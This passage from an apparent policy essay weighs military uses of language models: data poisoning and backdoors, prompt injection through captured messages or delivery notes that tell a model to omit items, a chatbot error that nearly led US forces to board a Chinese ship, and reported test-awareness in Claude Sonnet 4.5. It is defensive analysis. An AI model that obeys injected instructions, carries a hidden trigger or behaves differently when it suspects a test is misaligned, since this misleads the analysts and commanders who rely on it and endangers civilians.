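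Attackers can also examine the published filters and run their own pages through them until they find wording that passes. The web pages still have unknown authors, and a search won't find poisoned text that looks like ordinary prose.

A military-exclusive model lets a government choose every data source and vet every annotator. It would also allow different post-training. CNAS points out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work requires secrecy, deception of the enemy and sometimes force, all within strict limits of authority. That is a good argument for a military to have its own version of a model, but not necessarily to pretrain one from scratch.

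Purpose-built military systems also fail. CNAS notes that a timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991, and that Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Engineers can at least look for such errors in the code of conventional software, which they couldn't do with the weights of a military-exclusive model.

### Whether armed forces have enough data

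A general language model learns from trillions of words, and no armed force writes that much. If all three million Pentagon staff wrote 1,000 words every working day and the department kept everything, it would collect about 750 billion words a year, or roughly a trillion tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 15 years. A force of 200,000 people would need more than 200 years. Most of the text would be emails and routine forms, and it would be so sensitive that memorisation by the model would be a serious problem.

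A capable military-exclusive language model will therefore need outside text. Licensed books and news archives would help, and their authors are mostly identifiable. But if the developers still need web text to make the model useful, its training data will again include work by unknown authors, which the project was supposed to exclude.

The outlook is much better for narrower models, and the best recent evidence is Ukraine's agreement with Britain. War on the Rocks reports that the two governments signed it on 24 August 2026, making Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain can train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in return it offers Ukraine the support of its AI industry and researchers. Britain wanted this data even though it has a large defence ministry and decades of its own records, which suggests that recent data from a major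 war is both useful and scarce.

Battlefield data is likely to consist largely of drone video and other sensor recordings. It is well suited to training a model to recognise vehicles or guide a drone, but not to read Arabic or summarise a report. Unlike web text, it can usually be traced to its source, because a Ukrainian unit can say which drone recorded a video, where and when. If the British army faced different equipment in a different climate, it would have to test how well a model trained on this data worked there.

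Enemy deception can still contaminate this data. Russian troops put out decoy launchers, and a Ukrainian analyst may label one as real even when the video's provenance is well documented. Britain would also have to rely on labels that others had made under wartime pressure, unless it checked a sample against other evidence.

Britain's position also shows why cost isn't the only consideration. Some officials in London worry about a "kill switch", the ability of the United States or an American company to cut off a model that British forces depended on. A model that Britain trained itself, or one with published data and weights, would reduce that worry even if it did nothing about poisoning.

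### Hostile material in the input

Clean training data doesn't protect a model from false data it receives after training. Intelligence systems analyse material from or about the enemy, and some of that material will be deliberately false. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that the data military decision-support systems analyse is becoming a target in its own right, and that AI has made it easier to produce forged documents and synthetic images in bulk. Systems tend to work better with more data, which tempts armed forces to combine their own intelligence with commercial and open sources that an enemy can add material to.

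The simplest attack is to plant false information. An enemy can talk about an imaginary convoy on a radio channel it knows somebody is monitoring, or post pictures of an air defence battery that left last week. Human analysts have always had to deal with this kind of deception, but a model may deal with it worse, especially if it merges a reliable report and a planted rumour into one fluent paragraph. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly argue that targeting reports based on open sources are vulnerable to misinformation campaigns and military deception.

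Prompt injection, a newer method, means placing text in a model's input that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose troops capture a phone and a model summarises the messages on it. If one message contains an instruction to ignore a certain village, and the model follows it, the summary will leave the village out. This can happen even if the model has no backdoor and everyone who wrote its training data was honest.

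An enemy planning a particular operation will usually do better to corrupt the model's input than its training data. Poisoned web text has to survive filtering, training and post-training, and it has no effect until the military installs a new model, which happens rarely on classified networks. The attacker may never know whether it worked. A forged document can reach an analyst's queue within a day. A backdoor would still be attractive to a state that plans years ahead, particularly if the same model ends up in many systems.

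Isolation gives little protection here because analysts bring the hostile material into the isolated network. Restricting how the model is used helps more. If the model is allowed to read only reports from friendly units, an attacker will find it hard to get a forged document or a rare trigger to it, although those reports will still contain names of towns and weapons that could serve as ordinary triggers. Requiring the model to show the original passage beside each claim makes invented claims easier to catch, but not omissions.

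### The Chinese ship that almost got boarded

The case people now cite most often happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report written with the help of an AI chatbot wrongly said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The story comes from Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN report of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Later accounts repeat it without confirming it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN a comment.

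An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed troops were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war".

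The chatbot made a common kind of language model mistake, one that occurs with or without traceable data, and was not poisoned. None of the accounts describes tampering with the model's training data, its weights or the documents it read. *The Data Is the Target* reasonably uses the incident to illustrate the risk of combining sources, but because the article is about corrupted data, a reader could easily conclude that someone had corrupted the data in this case. The article also says the supposed components were going to Iran, while The Straits Times points out that CNN gave no destination.

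The Indian Express writes that the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of secret signals intelligence and open sources, but Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, quoting CNN, says the chatbot combined the two itself. The difference matters to a buyer because the remedy is to train analysts in the first case and to restrict what the software may search in the second. CNN also couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside government can tell how reasonable the mistake was.

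The incident also doesn't help much in choosing between a commercial model and a government one, because CNN couldn't determine which the analyst had used. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, many of the department's own tools would inherit the commercial models' errors and training data.

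### When a second look counts

The report on the Chinese ship looked like any other intelligence report. Several people presumably read it before the aircraft took off, but only the officials who checked it against the underlying intelligence found the error. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

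Human review is an independent check only if the reviewer could reach a different answer from the model's. For that, the reviewer needs the original material, enough time to read it and the authority to stop what happens next. Ideally, the reviewer also forms an opinion before seeing the model's. Suppose a model misidentifies 5% of cargoes. A reviewer who reads the manifests and catches nine in ten mistakes cuts the error rate to 0.5%, while one who sees only the finished reports and catches one in ten cuts it only to 4.5%. In both cases, the organisation can claim that a human checked every report.

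A War on the Rocks article cites accounts from Gaza of officers who spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified, which left little time to check the evidence. The same article describes the American strike on a school in Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly selected the target, the data was allegedly out of date and human oversight failed to catch the error. If the data was out of date, even a patient reviewer could have missed the error by consulting the same database, and a recent photograph would have been a much better check than a second person's approval.

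A second model can also review the first one's output, and CNAS recommends that agencies doing sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. This helps catch ordinary errors, since different models often make different mistakes. It protects less well against poisoned web text, because both developers may have crawled the same page, and not at all if both models are given the same forged document and treat it as genuine.

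### Deciding on supply reports

Suppose a logistics office receives 400 unclassified reports a day from its depots and wants a model to summarize them on one page each morning. A mistake would probably cause a late delivery or an unnecessary order, which somebody will notice at the next stock count and can usually correct.

Few enemies would bother to attack a model that summarizes supply and maintenance reports. A foreign intelligence service might want to read the reports, since many routine documents together can reveal how ready a force is, and that is a good reason to keep them on the department's own network. But using a backdoor to hide a shortage of brake pads would risk exposing the backdoor for almost no gain. A dishonest supplier has a more direct motive, and could hide an instruction in a delivery note so that the summary leaves out complaints about its products.

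The evidence is fairly easy to get. The office can check the developer's signature on the weights, then test the model on old reports whose consequences are already known. About 300 summaries without a serious failure would support a failure rate below 1%. However, the office should have the model start each summary from the original reports instead of repeatedly revising yesterday's. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem* describes a Microsoft study in which frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The article's author has an interest in that conclusion because he works for a company that sells AI tools with human supervision, but the office loses nothing by taking the precaution.

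Independent checks also take little work. Ordinary software can calculate the stock totals from the database, so the office doesn't need to rely on the model's numbers. A clerk can read a random 10% of the reports and compare them with the summary. If the model leaves out an important remark from each of four reports a day, the clerk has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of those reports within a week.

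The remaining risk is that the model will miss a rare but important remark, and the office already runs that risk with a tired clerk. A commercial model with no power to place orders is a sensible choice here, even though its training data can't be traced, because the data's origin makes almost no difference to this task. A military-exclusive model would be a waste of money, and a model with published data would be fine if it passed the same tests.

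The answer would change if a commander started to rely on the same summary to decide whether there were enough shells for an attack. An error would then do much more harm, and an enemy would have a reason to cause one. Khlaaf's warning that small administrative errors can end up in operational decisions applies to this kind of change in use. The approval should therefore state who may use the summary and for what purpose.

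### Deciding on a list of targets

Suppose an intelligence unit wants a model to read intercepted messages and open sources and rank 10,000 possible targets, so that analysts can examine the top 50 each day. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes Marines at sea who already used generative AI for a related task, sorting foreign intelligence and alerting their superiors to possible threats. But ranking people and buildings for attack is very different from sorting reports for attention.

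A wrong entry at the top of the list could get civilians killed, which can't be undone, and a missing entry could leave a launcher free to fire. The enemy has good reason to cause both errors and several ways to do so. It can write some of the open sources, speak on the intercepted channels, or hide instructions in documents it expects to be captured. It may also have planted a backdoor years earlier that is triggered by the name of a town. AI Now's argument is strong in the case of the backdoor, because the supplier can't say who wrote the web pages that mention the town and the buyer can't keep the town's name out of the input.

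To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the unit would need about 3,000 failure-free cases with known answers, but intelligence rarely confirms answers such as whether a building was empty. Past strikes are a biased sample because investigators examine places that were hit much more often than places that weren't.

Tests may also make a model look better behaved than it is. CNAS reports that in some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this. Those tests concerned misaligned behaviour rather than target selection, and the model is now a year old, but the results are a reason to make tests as much like real work as possible. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon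 to develop a standard framework for assessing models, and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing them before purchase. Both measures could improve the evidence on how a finished model behaves, but neither would reveal who wrote its training data.

Human review can catch false targets, but a rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't protect against sabotage by omission. An analyst who carefully examines the top 50 entries can reject a school or a hospital that doesn't belong there, but will never see the launcher that the model moved to position 5,000. If the unit also examined 50 random entries from the rest of the list, the chance of finding that launcher on a given day would be about 0.5%.

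Careful review also uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. One officer spending 20 seconds on each candidate can review 50 in about 17 minutes. Spending half an hour on each, with the original intercepts and a recent picture, takes 25 hours, or a full day's work for three analysts. If a unit has those analysts, it might do better to let them choose the candidates as well. Otherwise, it will be tempted to go back to 20-second reviews.

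None of the four options makes this ranking acceptable on present evidence. A model with published data has an advantage over a commercial model because the unit could search the corpus for the names of local towns and weapons, but it would make more unintended errors if it also understood the language less well. A military-exclusive model would make the planted backdoor much less likely, but it would still process hostile material, make errors and leave things out without any sign in the output. Those problems justify refusing the ranking even without any suspicion about the training data.

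The unit could still use a restricted commercial model to search and translate intercepts, with the original beside every translation, while analysts who know the language decide which messages matter. The model could still miss a message, so the unit should also search by other means, such as an ordinary keyword search, which can't contain this kind of backdoor. A narrow military model could look for launchers in drone pictures. It would be a fairly independent check because a forged message can't change the pictures, although it might mistake a decoy for a launcher.

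If commanders still want a ranking, they can first run a trial for several months in which analysts make their own list without seeing the model's, and the unit acts only on the analysts' list. Officers would then investigate a sample of the disagreements, including candidates that analysts ranked high and the model ranked low. This would give the unit its first real estimate of what the model leaves out, though an enemy with a backdoor could still wait to use it until the trial was over.
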